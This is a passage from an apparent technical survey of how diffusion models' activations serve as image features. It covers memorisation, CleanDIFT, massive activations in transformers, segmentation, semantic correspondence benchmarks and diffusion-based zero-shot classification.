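The peak seems to depend on the model having learned general patterns. When Li, Zhang and colleagues trained U-Nets on between 256 and 32,768 CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy peaked at moderate noise for the larger sets but fell steadily as noise increased for the smallest. The same change occurred within a single training run on 4,096 pictures, where the peak was clear up to 7.5 million training samples (counting repeats). By 15 million, it was disappearing and the model had begun to reproduce its training pictures. They did not prove that memorisation causes this change.

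Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles*, followed this up with a measure that needs no labels. Self-supervised encoders typically learn to produce similar activations for altered copies of one picture and different activations for different pictures. To test whether a denoiser does the same, the researchers alter each training picture in several ways, add noise, and split the activations h into two parts:

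h = s + r

The stable part s is the average over all altered copies of the picture, and r is what remains for a particular copy. They then look for the directions in which s varies most relative to r. If λᵢ is the variance of s divided by the variance of r along direction i, and there are d directions, the Invariant Contamination Ratio is

ICR = 1 / (1 + (1/d) Σᵢ λᵢ)

ICR is 0.25 if the stable part varies three times as much as the remainder on average, and it approaches 1 if the remainder dominates. In practice, two altered copies of each picture are enough to estimate ICR.

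On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, ICR was lowest at the noise levels where classification accuracy was highest, so it could help researchers choose a noise level without labelled data. But the alterations determine what counts as contamination. If they include cropping, for example, information about position counts as contamination, even though segmentation and depth estimation need it. A noise level chosen this way may suit classification better than those tasks.

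During training on the full CIFAR-10 and ImageNet training sets, ICR fell steadily along with FID. With small subsets of 4,096 to 20,000 pictures, it fell and then rose. Li, Jia and colleagues also generated 10,000 pictures at various points in training and used a separate encoder to count near-copies of training pictures. They found almost none when ICR was lowest, and the number began to rise only afterwards.

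A comparison of two models suggests why. In the model trained on 50,000 pictures, the variance of the stable part kept growing throughout training, while that of the remainder grew only slightly. In the model trained on 4,096 pictures, the variance of the stable part stopped growing, but that of the remainder continued to grow. The second model seems to have run out of general patterns to learn and begun to store details specific to individual pictures.

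### Features without added noise

The timestep and the noise have different effects, so the theory doesn't necessarily imply that good features require a noisy input. The timestep influences how much detail the denoiser ignores, while the noise hides part of the picture. Stracke and colleagues wanted to keep the timestep's effect without hiding any of the picture. Giving the denoiser a clean picture with a higher timestep doesn't work well, because it wasn't trained on that combination. The researchers also found that the noise contaminates the features. At timestep 261, activations computed from the noise alone account for a substantial share of the variation in the activations for a noisy photograph.

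Their method, CleanDIFT, starts with a copy of the denoiser that receives the clean picture and no timestep. The original denoiser receives a noisy version of the same picture. Training adjusts the copy to minimise

L = −Σₖ cos(pₖ(cₖ(x₀), t), fₖ(xₜ, t))

where cₖ and fₖ are the activations of the copy and the original at layer k, and pₖ is a small network that adapts the copy's activations to timestep t. The sum covers 11 layers, and each picture appears with three different noise levels. The copy therefore learns a single set of features from which the original's features at any timestep can be approximated. Training took 400 steps of eight pictures each, or about 30 minutes on one graphics card. Researchers usually discard the small networks afterwards.

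On NYUv2, replacing Stable Diffusion's noisy features with clean ones cut the error of a linear depth probe from 0.469 to 0.444. A probe trained on the noisy features also did better when given the clean ones (0.453), so the two sets of features must be similar. But DINOv2's error was only 0.344, so noise explains only a small part of the gap between Stable Diffusion and the best self-supervised encoder. Clean features also raised accuracy at matching object parts from 59.6 to 61.4 percent, even though the older method averaged over eight draws of noise. On the same test, the gain was 8.1 points for Flux, a transformer.

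CleanDIFT did better than the original features at their best timestep on segmentation, but only slightly better on classification. Stracke and colleagues expected the small improvement on classification because averaging the activations over the whole picture already removes much of the noise. These are not strictly frozen features, since training changes the copy's weights. However, the training target comes entirely from the original denoiser, without task labels or another encoder, so most of the improvement probably comes from making existing information easier to read.

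### Learning which features to use

Another approach is to let the task determine the layer, timestep and channels. (A channel is one of the numbers that a layer computes at every position.) Listopadov, Nakhodnov and Alanov (2026), in *POLICY-MASK*, trained a small network to make all three choices for each picture, with a fixed limit on the number of channels. There are about 10¹⁷⁹ ways to choose 128 channels from 1,280, so trying them all is impossible. Instead, the network makes random choices, and training raises the probability of those that lead to good results:

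update = (R − c) · ∇[log P(timestep) + log P(layer) + (1/b) · log P(channels)]

The reward R is high when a small decoder performs the task well with the chosen features, c is a running average of past rewards, and b is the number of channels. The last term is a sum over b choices, so without the factor 1/b it would outweigh the other two. Meanwhile, a separate "student" network learns to perform the task and imitate the chosen features, and it is the only network that runs after training.

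The table shows segmentation scores (mIoU, in percent) with features from Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Selection method | Channels | ADE20K | Cityscapes | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed layer and timestep, all channels | 1,280 | 37.4 | 68.6 | 73.5 |
| Fixed layer, timestep and channels | 128 | 33.8 | 62.9 | 68.1 |
| Channels that best separate the classes | 128 | 36.4 | 65.7 | 71.0 |
| Policy-Mask | 128 | 38.9 | 70.2 | 74.8 |

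Policy-Mask did better with a tenth of the channels than the fixed method did with all of them. But it could also choose the layer and timestep, so the result doesn't show that the other channels were harmful. In a separate test on ADE20K without the factor 1/b, choosing only the timestep scored 31.8 percent, choosing the timestep and layer scored 33.3 percent, and choosing the timestep, layer and channels scored 31.7 percent. The choice of layer may account for much of the benefit.

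Listopadov and colleagues ran that test only once. When they trained the full method three times in a slightly different setup, it averaged 37.7 percent with a spread of 0.7, compared with 36.8 percent without the factor 1/b. Differences of about one percentage point between methods are therefore uncertain.

### Separating the encoder from the decoder

A better architecture might make the search for a good layer less important. In an ordinary diffusion transformer, the same blocks identify what the picture contains and then predict the fine detail. A Decoupled Diffusion Transformer (DDT) splits this work between an encoder, which computes features from the noisy picture, and a decoder, which uses those features and the noisy picture to predict the velocity.

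Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026), in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, argue that the encoder's residual connections still get in the way. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output:

Hₗ = Hₗ₋₁ + f(Hₗ₋₁)

Residual connections can carry low-level detail from early blocks through the encoder. DDT-RFE removes them, using Hₗ = f(Hₗ₋₁), so each block has to transform everything it receives. To preserve detail for the decoder, DDT-RFE adds up the initial patch features and the outputs of all the encoder blocks at the end. Its starting weights are also chosen carefully, because transformers without residual connections are hard to train.

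Both designs were trained on ImageNet for 80 passes through the data, and their features were not aligned to DINOv2, so any semantic structure came from denoising and the class labels. The table compares the best single block and noise level for each model.

| Measure | DDT, large | DDT-RFE, large | DDT, extra large | DDT-RFE, extra large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder / decoder blocks | 20 / 4 | 12 / 12 | 22 / 6 | 14 / 14 |
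| Objects located without labels, VOC2012 (%) | 42.5 | 58.4 | 41.3 | 57.8 |
| Segmentation, VOC2012 (mIoU) | 50.5 | 57.0 | 53.8 | 59.8 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K (mIoU) | 25.8 | 26.8 | 27.9 | 27.6 |
| Image quality (FID, lower is better) | 8.98 | 7.68 | 7.27 | 6.81 |

The improvement was large for finding the main object but small or absent for ADE20K's crowded scenes, where a single block may no longer contain enough detail. When Ji, Martens and Lucey combined features from several blocks, DDT-RFE performed better on ADE20K at both sizes.

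Removing the residual connections seems essential. Making only the other two changes to an ordinary large DDT worsened its FID to 10.90 and its VOC2012 segmentation score to 43.1. The final sum also matters, but less than removing it alone suggests. That raised DDT-RFE's FID to 16.81, but also removing the learned scaling factors on each block's output brought it back down to 8.34.

The choice of layer also mattered less in DDT-RFE. Its encoder's final output was 1.2 points worse than its best block at classifying ImageNet pictures, compared with 7.8 points in the large DDT. The best block was still in the middle, at 8 of 12, so abstraction doesn't increase all the way to the last block even with a separate encoder and no residual connections.

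### Massive activations in transformers

Even at the right layer and timestep, raw activations from a diffusion transformer can give poor results. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (Gan, Tu and colleagues, 2025) traces this to a few channels with values more than 100 times larger than normal. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, channel 676 averages −44.5 at every position in the picture, while the median channel has a magnitude of 0.21. Flux has two such channels, and the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 2.1 has none.

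These channels spoil cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two patches. Suppose both patches have a value of −44.5 in the massive channel, and their other channels are completely unrelated and have a total length of 10. Their similarity is

44.5² / (44.5² + 10²) = 0.95

although it would be 0 without the massive channel. Unrelated and identical patches now differ by only 0.05. Small fluctuations in the massive channels can then matter more than real differences in content. In Flux, one of these channels varies between patches with a standard deviation of 8.5, about 65 times the size of the median channel.

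The transformer itself rescales these values before using them. At the start of each block, a layer called AdaLN computes

ẑ = (1 + γ) · LayerNorm(z) + β

where LayerNorm standardises the activations at each position, and γ and β contain a separate value for each channel, calculated from the timestep and usually the prompt. Gan, Tu and colleagues found that this greatly reduces the massive channels. They therefore read the activations after AdaLN instead of before it, which requires no training.

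With Flux, this raised accuracy at matching object parts from 29.9 to 65.3 percent, and setting the remaining large channels to zero raised it to 67.1. Most of the benefit depends on the timestep. In a related test, calculating γ and β from the timestep alone gave 60.9 percent, while using only the prompt gave 20.3, worse than the raw activations. The segmentation score on ADE20K also rose, from 43.8 to 53.6. Cosine similarity can't fully explain the segmentation gain, because a trained segmentation network could learn to ignore a few channels. AdaLN's adjustments to the other channels may also help.

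Comparing U-Nets and transformers can therefore be misleading if researchers read features from both in the same way. Kim and colleagues, for instance, saw little spatial structure in DiT's features and attributed this to how transformers combine information from the whole image. Massive activations, which also occur in DiT, may be part of the reason.

The extreme channels appear to help the generator draw fine detail. In *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), disrupting them in a single layer damaged textures and small features such as eyes and hair, but left the objects and layout largely intact. Disrupting the same number of ordinary channels had almost no visible effect. The massive values barely changed across 1,000 prompts but grew as the noise decreased, which fits this role. They also form recognisable patterns across the picture. Gan, Zhao and colleagues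 therefore keep these channels when extracting features, but first rescale each one across all positions so that it no longer dominates feature comparisons.

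## Matching and segmenting objects with frozen features

The first demonstration that a denoiser's activations can be used to segment pictures came from Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*. They used U-Nets that had each learned to generate one kind of picture, such as faces or horses. Their aim was to label every pixel of a new photograph after seeing only 20 to 50 labelled ones, with classes as fine as a horse's mane or a person's eyelashes. The method has four steps:

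1. Add noise to the photograph at timesteps 50, 150 and 250.
2. Pass each noisy version through the frozen U-Net and keep the activations of five blocks in its second half.
3. Enlarge these activations to the size of the photograph and join them, which gives 8,448 numbers for each pixel.
4. Train ten small neural networks to predict a pixel's class from its numbers, and let them vote.

Using several blocks helps because those near the bottleneck were better for large objects and later ones were better for small objects. The table compares the diffusion features' segmentation scores (mIoU, in percent) with those of a masked autoencoder, the self-supervised encoder SwAV, and DatasetGAN, which uses a GAN's activations to label generated pictures and then trains a segmentation network on them.

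| Method | Bedrooms | Faces | Cats | Horses | Celebrity faces | ADE20K bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen denoiser | 49.4 | 59.1 | 53.7 | 65.0 | 59.9 | 34.6 |
| Masked autoencoder | 45.0 | 58.8 | 52.4 | 63.4 | 57.8 | 31.7 |
| SwAV | 42.4 | 56.9 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 30.6 |
| DatasetGAN | 31.3 | 57.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | – | – |

Baranchuk and colleagues pretrained the masked autoencoder and SwAV on the same pictures as the denoiser, so extra data can't explain the denoiser's lead. But the lead over the masked autoencoder is small. On faces and cats it is less than the variation between repeated runs, and the first four test sets contain only 20 or 30 pictures each. On the last two, which contain 500 and 650 pictures, the denoiser led by 2 to 3 points. The size of the small networks on top seems to matter little, because doubling their width or depth changed the scores by no more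 than 0.2 points.

### Segmenting without labelled pixels

This approach needs a good diffusion model for each kind of picture. Stable Diffusion covers a much wider range of subjects, which let researchers try segmentation without any labelled pictures.

DiffSeg, a 2023 method, relies on Stable Diffusion's self-attention maps. Self-attention works like the cross-attention between pictures and words, except that each position in the picture attends to the other positions. Every position therefore has a map of where it looks, and positions on the same object tend to have similar maps. DiffSeg averages the maps from several layers, starts with a regular grid of positions, and merges two maps P and Q if the distance

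D(P, Q) = ½ · [KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)]

is below a threshold. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical maps and grows as they differ. Each pixel then joins the merged map that has the highest value at that pixel. DiffSeg can separate a dog from a sofa in this way, but it can't name either. The threshold also determines whether a shirt and the person wearing it count as one object or two.

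ODISE, another 2023 method, also names the objects it segments, and can use names that were not in its training data. It passes a photograph through the frozen Stable Diffusion U-Net once. Stable Diffusion takes a caption as input, so a small network called an implicit captioner converts CLIP's code for the photograph into a substitute caption. A mask generator outlines the objects, and ODISE names each one by comparing its code with the text codes of possible class names and by using CLIP's classification of the outlined region.

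ODISE leaves the denoiser unchanged, unlike tuned systems such as DiGSeg, but it trains its mask generator on labelled outlines. Its results can't show how much of the segmentation came from Stable Diffusion, because the outlines depend partly on the mask generator and the object names partly on CLIP. DiffSeg adds no trained parts, so it is more direct evidence that the denoiser itself groups pixels into objects.

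### Matching parts between pictures

Another test of frozen features is semantic correspondence, which means finding the same part on two different objects, such as the left ear of two cats. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*, introduced a method called DIFT that does this without any training:

1. Add noise to both pictures at the same timestep (261 out of 1,000 for Stable Diffusion 2.1).
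2. Pass each picture through the U-Net once, with a prompt such as "a photo of a cat", and keep the output of the second of four blocks in the U-Net's second half.
3. Do this for eight random draws of noise and average the results.
4. Given a point p₁ in the first picture, choose the point in the second picture whose features are most similar:

p₂ = argmax cos(F₁(p₁), F₂(p)), over all points p

The usual benchmark is SPair-71k, whose test set has 12,234 pairs of photographs in 18 categories. A match is correct if its distance from the right point is at most 10 percent of the longer side of the target object's bounding box. For a dog 300 pixels long, that is 30 pixels.

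DIFT matched 59.5 percent of points correctly, compared with 41.4 percent for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on much the same data as DIFT's diffusion model. Among models trained on ImageNet without labels, a diffusion model scored 52.0 percent and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, scored 36.7 percent. Tang and colleagues suggest that denoising forces a network to learn informative features for every pixel, whereas DINO and OpenCLIP learn by comparing whole images. The VAE encoder did far worse than the denoising U-Net, so most of the useful structure arises in the U-Net.

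DIFT's layer and timestep came from a search on SPair-71k itself, which may have raised its score slightly, although the best layers of DINO and OpenCLIP were also chosen by search. With the same settings, DIFT scored 81.2 percent on PF-WILLOW, an easier benchmark, compared with 80.0 percent for the best system trained on labelled matches. The class name in the prompt contributed little, since an empty prompt still gave 57.6 percent on SPair-71k.

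Using inversion instead of random noise gave similar results. Information about object parts therefore seems much less fragile than information about physical plausibility, which Esmati and colleagues found was readable only when inversion was accurate.

Tang and colleagues also used frozen features to track objects through videos, copying object labels from frame to frame by matching similar features. On DAVIS, a video segmentation benchmark, the ImageNet diffusion model scored 75.7 and DINO scored 71.4 on a measure that averages region and boundary accuracy.

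### Combining diffusion features with DINOv2

DINOv2 removed most of the advantage that diffusion features had over DINO. In *A Tale of Two Features* (2023), frozen features from Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 57.2 percent on SPair-71k, and those from DINOv2 scored 55.6. But the two often failed on different points:

| Result on SPair-71k | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 39.7% |
| Only DINOv2 correct | 15.8% |
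| Only Stable Diffusion correct | 15.3% |
| Both wrong | 29.2% |

The researchers scaled each set of features to length 1 and joined them with equal weights. The cosine similarity of the combined features is then the average of the two networks' similarities, so a false match that scores high with only one network may lose to a match that scores fairly high with both. The combination scored 64.0 percent. Always choosing the correct network would have scored about 71 percent, so averaging achieved roughly half of the possible improvement.

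Stable Diffusion's matches are also smoother than DINOv2's. If one point on a car matches a point on another car, its neighbours should usually match nearby points. The researchers measured how abruptly the matches changed between neighbouring pixels. The average was 10.2 for DINOv2, 5.9 for Stable Diffusion, 6.0 for the combination and 3.4 for the correct matches. Stable Diffusion matched points much more accurately than DINOv2 on potted plants (54.8 percent to 30.7) and televisions (53.3 to 24.2). The four corners of a television look alike, so Stable Diffusion's advantage there probably comes from representing where each part is on the object. DINOv2 was more accurate on people (68.2 to 55.0) and dogs (64.6 to 53.7).

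The overall ranking therefore depends on which objects are in the test. On nine categories chosen for *SemGeo-Gen* (2026), DINOv2 scored 49.0 percent, Stable Diffusion 46.6 and the combination 54.0.

A better matching procedure can replace part of what Stable Diffusion contributes. *Gromov Wasserstein Optimal Transport for Semantic Correspondences* (2026) matches points jointly, so that nearby points on one object tend to match nearby points on the other. Using only DINOv2 features, this greatly narrowed the gap to methods that use Stable Diffusion, with less computation. The gap remained largest for plants and televisions.

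Another method, DistillDIFT, trains DINOv2 to imitate the combined features. In results listed in *Shape-of-You* (2026), it scored 59.8 percent on SPair-71k, compared with 63.5 percent for the combination. On AP-10K, a set of animal photographs, both scored 65.5 percent for animals of the same species. But DistillDIFT lost some of the combination's precision. When a match on SPair-71k had to be within 1 percent of the object's size from the correct point, DistillDIFT scored 5.7 percent and the combination scored 8.8 percent.

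### Using many noise levels

DIFT uses one timestep, but different timesteps provide different information. Diffusion Hyperfeatures, a 2023 method by Luo and colleagues, learns how to combine many layers and timesteps into one description of each pixel:

d = Σ w(l, t) · B(l)[F(l, t)]

Here F(l, t) contains the features from layer l at timestep t, B(l) is a small network that converts each layer's features to a common form, and w(l, t) is a learned weight. Training uses pictures with labelled matching points (keypoints), so this no longer tests frozen features alone.

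Choi (2026), in *Diffusion Trajectory Modeling for Semantic Correspondence*, instead treats each patch's features as a sequence across 31 timesteps, from 20 to 620, all taken from a single block of Flux. A Mamba sequence model processes each patch's features in order, a convolutional network mixes in information from neighbouring patches, and a second Mamba produces the final description. Training on keypoints makes the descriptions of matching patches similar and those of other patches different.

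Choi compared four ways of using the same frozen Flux model. SPair-U uses the same pictures as SPair-71k but different keypoints, which were not in the trained methods' training data.

| Method | Trained on keypoints | SPair-71k | SPair-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| One timestep | No | 61.1% | 53.4% |
| Average over timesteps | No | 64.1% | 54.9% |
| Learned weights, as in Hyperfeatures | Yes | 75.1% | 54.6% |
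| Sequence model | Yes | 80.5% | 58.7% |

To test whether the order of the timesteps mattered, Choi trained the sequence model on shuffled timesteps. Its score on SPair-71k fell to 76.2 percent when every picture had the same shuffled order, and to 74.1 percent when each picture had its own. Choi concludes that the order itself reflects meaning. But using the same shuffled order for every picture removes no information, because the model could learn which position corresponds to which timestep. The score more likely fell to 76.2 percent because Mamba learns more easily from features that change gradually.

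The sequence model's advantage may also depend on the generator. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it scored 62.3 percent, below the 64.9 percent that Choi lists for the original Hyperfeatures, which combines several layers as well as timesteps.

### Left and right

In many matching errors, a network confuses a part with its mirror image, such as a left eye with a right eye. Wang (2026), in *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, found that these swaps made up 32 percent of frozen DINOv2's errors on SPair-71k. In a separate test, Wang gave each network two points, the correct part and its mirror partner, and checked which had features more similar to the point being matched. Random guessing would be right half the time.

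| Network | All cases | Position favours the wrong part |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 58.6% | 33.6% |
| DINOv3, frozen | 64.9% | 36.1% |
| GeoAware-SC, trained (DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion) | 90.6% | 81.6% |
| MARCO, trained (DINOv2 only) | 91.4% | 84.6% |

The last column covers cases where the correct part is on the opposite side of the object in the second picture, for example because the animal has turned around. DINOv2 and DINOv3 did worse than chance on these cases, so their features must partly encode the side of the object where a part appears in the picture.

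GeoAware-SC, from *Telling Left from Right* (2023), uses features from both DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion. *MARCO* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) uses only DINOv2, with small trainable modules added inside the network and a trained head that enlarges the grid of features. MARCO scores slightly higher than GeoAware-SC, which shows that a system can learn to tell left from right without diffusion features.

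Wang did not test a frozen diffusion model by itself, so it is unclear whether Stable Diffusion or Flux confuses left and right less often than DINOv2 does. Choi found that mirrored parts in Flux follow similar paths through the timesteps and still cause errors after training, so diffusion features don't eliminate the confusion.

Most of MARCO's improvement on the difficult cases appears in its head. Matching found the correct side in 36.1 percent of these cases with the features from before the head and in 84.4 percent with those from after it, even when Wang shrank the enlarged grid back to its original size. The head receives only the earlier features, so these must have contained the information needed to tell left from right, in a form that cosine similarity could not use. Matching by cosine similarity therefore tests how a network arranges its features, and can greatly underestimate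 the information they contain.

### How much training contributes

The same issue affects the comparison between diffusion models and self-supervised encoders. The table lists SPair-71k scores at the usual 10 percent tolerance. The "per point" score pools all keypoints, while the "per image" score averages the scores of individual image pairs. The per-image score is often several points lower, and researchers do not always report both.

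| Features | Trained on keypoints | Per point | Per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (DIFT) | No | 59.5% | 52.9% |
| DINOv2 | No | 57.0% | – |
| DINOv3 | No | 61.1% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DINOv2 | No | 64.0% | – |
| Flux | No | 67.1% | 61.1% |
| Flux with a sequence model | Yes | – | 80.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DINOv2 (GeoAware-SC) | Yes | 88.0% | 85.6% |
| DINOv2 (MARCO) | Yes | 88.6% | 85.8% |

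Flux scores highest among frozen networks, 6 points above DINOv3, once researchers correct for Flux's massive activations. This is good evidence that diffusion features remain competitive for direct matching, but the size of the lead is uncertain. Wang measured 61.1 percent for DINOv3 and cites another team's result of 50.6 percent for a DINOv3 model of the same size. That gap is larger than Flux's lead, so a difference in image resolution, scoring or feature extraction can evidently matter more than the choice between Flux and DINOv3.

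Not all diffusion models have such good features. Ji and colleagues got 35.2 percent from their extra-large DDT and 39.9 percent from DDT-RFE, the version without residual connections in its encoder. Both had trained only on ImageNet at a resolution of 256 × 256. The older U-Net that Tang and colleagues tested had also trained only on ImageNet, but it scored 52.0 percent with larger pictures, so the amount of training data can't fully explain the lower scores.

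Training on keypoints removes the advantage of diffusion features. In *A Tale of Two Features*, adding one small trained layer put DINOv2 ahead of Stable Diffusion, 69.9 percent to 66.3, although combining the two still scored highest, at 74.6. By 2026, MARCO had overtaken GeoAware-SC without using a diffusion model. Cuttano and colleagues report that MARCO is three times smaller and ten times faster than systems that combine DINOv2 with a diffusion model, and that it leads GeoAware-SC by 4 points. When Wang ran the released versions of MARCO and GeoAware-SC, the lead was only 0.6 points averaged over keypoints and 0.2 averaged over images.

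The evidence is more mixed for other spatial tasks. DINOv2 was clearly better than Stable Diffusion at estimating depth with a linear probe, even after Stracke and colleagues removed the noise from Stable Diffusion's features. In Baranchuk's segmentation comparison, the denoiser did better than the encoders, but the comparison predates DINOv2, and those encoders were trained on far fewer images than DINOv2 was.

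High scores after training can also overstate how well a system matches arbitrary points. Training raised Choi's score with Flux by 19.4 points on SPair-71k but by only 5.3 on the new keypoints of SPair-U. Cuttano and colleagues found that ordinary keypoint training can make DINOv2 worse than the frozen original at matching points outside the training set. To prevent this, MARCO also trains on matches that it finds itself across the rest of the object.

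New kinds of animal were much less of a problem than new keypoints. On AP-10K, training raised Choi's score for animals from families absent from the training data from 48.9 to 77.9 percent. The model had learned to find particular landmarks, such as eyes and paws, and could still find them on unfamiliar animals.

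## Recognising what an image shows

A network can match one cat's ear to another's without identifying either animal as a cat. Researchers have tested recognition by training a small classifier on the denoiser's activations, or by using the whole model as a classifier and choosing the class name that best helps it remove noise from the image. The two methods can give different results, because a model may use a class name well without representing the class simply in its activations.

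### Classifying pictures from activations

In *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied models trained to generate CIFAR-10 pictures without class labels. They added noise to each picture, averaged one layer's activations over all positions, and trained a linear probe on the result. After trying many layers and noise levels, they got the best features from the middle of the U-Net's second half, with only a little noise.

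The probe classified 88.5 percent of images correctly using Ho and colleagues' original model and 95.9 percent using EDM, a later and better generator. SimCLR, a self-supervised encoder, scored 94.0 percent with a smaller network and 96.4 percent with a larger one. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, EDM scored 50.0 percent and a smaller SimCLR network scored 53.5 percent, but Xiang and colleagues lacked the resources to train EDM to its full potential there.

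Mukhopadhyay, Gwilliam and colleagues (2023), in *Do text-free diffusion models learn discriminative visual representations?*, turned to full-size ImageNet photographs. Their U-Net had learned to generate these without labels or captions. A linear probe on one block scored 64.9 percent, and they suspected that simple averaging was discarding useful information. They tried three larger read-outs while keeping the U-Net's weights frozen:

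- An attention head, a small transformer, learns how to combine the activations at different positions.
- DifFormer does the same with three blocks at each of three timesteps.
- DifFeed runs the U-Net twice. Small trained layers convert activations from the second half of the network and add them to the first half during the second run.

| Network | Read-out | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion U-Net | Linear | 64.9% |
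| Diffusion U-Net | Attention head | 74.6% |
| Diffusion U-Net | DifFormer | 76.0% |
| Diffusion U-Net | DifFeed | 77.0% |
| SimCLR | Linear | 69.3% |
| Masked autoencoder | Linear | 73.5% |
| SwAV | Linear | 75.3% |

The larger read-outs give the diffusion model an advantage in this table. In a fairer test on 50 ImageNet classes, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave every network an attention head of similar size. SimCLR and the masked autoencoder both scored 93.6 percent, and the diffusion model scored 91.1. Combining features from several layers raised the masked autoencoder only to 94.1 percent, while combining the diffusion model's features raised it to 94.2 with DifFormer and 94.9 with DifFeed. This larger gain suggests that the diffusion model spreads class information over more blocks and timesteps.

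The best block also changed with the task. For ImageNet it was block 24 of 37, but for bird species it was the bottleneck, block 19. By contrast, Kim and colleagues had found that the bottleneck in Stable Diffusion did badly on pet breeds. On sets of similar-looking birds, dogs, cars and aircraft, but not flowers, the linear probe did worse than SimCLR, while all three larger read-outs beat both SimCLR and SwAV.

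### Which parts of the recipe matter

Off-the-shelf diffusion models combine many design choices, any of which might be responsible for their features. In *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) changed these choices one at a time. They started with a 24-block diffusion transformer, retrained it after each change, and fitted a linear probe to the output of block 12. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

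| Change | ImageNet probe accuracy | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5% | 11.6 |
| Stop giving the model class labels | 62.5% | 30.9 |
| Remove the autoencoder's perceptual loss | 58.4% | 54.3 |
| Remove the autoencoder's adversarial loss | 59.0% | 75.6 |
| Train more on lightly noised pictures | 63.4% | 93.2 |

Removing the class labels from the model's input made its features more useful for recognising classes. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that a model has less need to infer the class when given it as an input.

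The perceptual loss compares the autoencoder's reconstructions with the originals, using a network trained on ImageNet labels. Removing it lowered the score by 4.1 points. Some of the semantic content in an ordinary latent diffusion model therefore comes from human labels through the autoencoder, even if the denoiser never receives a label.

They then replaced the autoencoder with PCA. Each patch of 16 × 16 colour pixels contains 768 numbers, and PCA compresses these to a much shorter code. If V contains the PCA directions, the noisy patch is

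x̃ = Vᵀ(Vx + σε)

so the noise affects only the directions that PCA keeps. Probe accuracy rose to 65.1 percent. Codes of 16 or 32 numbers worked best, and three other kinds of compression showed the same pattern. Adding noise directly to all 768 pixel values gave only 23.6 percent.

A calculation suggests why compression matters so much. If every pixel in a 16 × 16 patch receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the patch's average brightness changes by only about σ/16, so the denoiser can recover the patch's broad content by averaging, without using the rest of the picture. Strong noise in the compressed code corrupts that broad content directly. The denoiser must then infer it from the surrounding patches, which requires having learned something about objects and scenes.

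After further simplifications, the model predicted the original picture directly and scored 64.5 percent. Using one fixed noise level instead of many lowered the score to 61.5 percent. Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that the features come mainly from learning to denoise, and that the gradual diffusion process helps but is not essential.

FID got much worse over the steps in the table while probe accuracy rose overall, so recognition can improve as image quality falls. Xiang and colleagues found that better generators usually had better features, but they mostly compared versions of one recipe. In their experiments, a model with 64 noise levels instead of 1,000 could not generate meaningful pictures, yet its best probe score was less than three points lower. A model can therefore learn good features without generating good images, although training it to generate better images may also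 improve its features.

With longer training and a larger encoder, the simplified model reached 75.0 percent, compared with 75.8 for a masked autoencoder and 77.6 for MoCo v3. With a smaller encoder, it reached 66.6 percent, compared with 68.0 for the masked autoencoder and 76.7 for MoCo v3. These comparisons date from January 2024, and the newer encoder PE-Core-G scores above 80 percent. The changes that brought the simplified model this close also left it unable to generate good images. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' model, which can still generate images, was about 10 points behind SwAV with a linear probe.

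### Using the whole model as a classifier

A model that generates pictures from class names can classify a photograph without further training. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) and *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) independently proposed the same basic method. The method adds noise to the photograph, has the model remove it once under each class prompt, such as "a photo of a cat", and chooses the class whose prompt gives the smallest error.

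The justification starts from Bayes' rule. The probability of class c given picture x is

p(c | x) = p(c) · p(x | c) / Σₖ p(k) · p(x | k)

where the sum covers all the classes. If every class is equally likely beforehand, the p(c) and p(k) terms cancel, and the best class is the one under which the model considers the picture most probable.

A diffusion model can't calculate p(x | c) exactly, but its training loss comes from a lower bound:

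log p(x | c) ≥ −E[Σₜ wₜ ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²] + E[log p(x | x₁, c)] + C

Here x₁ is the least noisy version of the picture and C is the same for every class. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues drop the middle term, which is small, and give every timestep equal weight, as Ho and colleagues did in training. This leaves the average error

D(c) = E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

and substituting −D(c) for log p(x | c) in Bayes' rule gives

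p(c | x) ≈ exp(−D(c)) / Σₖ exp(−D(k))

This is an approximation, because a lower bound ranks the classes correctly only if it falls short of the true value by a similar amount for each class, and because equal weights change the bound. Even so, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet reached 79.1 percent accuracy with equal weights, compared with 74.0 percent with the weights in the exact bound.

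As an example, suppose the photograph shows a cat and there are three classes. The errors below are invented:

| Noise added | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 41.0 | 41.6 | 41.9 |
| Medium | 18.2 | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| Heavy | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Average | 21.8 | 22.5 | 22.6 |

"Cat" has the lowest average, although "dog" was slightly lower under heavy noise. The averages for "dog" and "fox" are 0.7 and 0.8 higher than the average for "cat". The exponentials exp(0), exp(−0.7) and exp(−0.8) are 1, 0.50 and 0.45, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 51 percent for "cat", 26 percent for "dog" and 23 percent for "fox".

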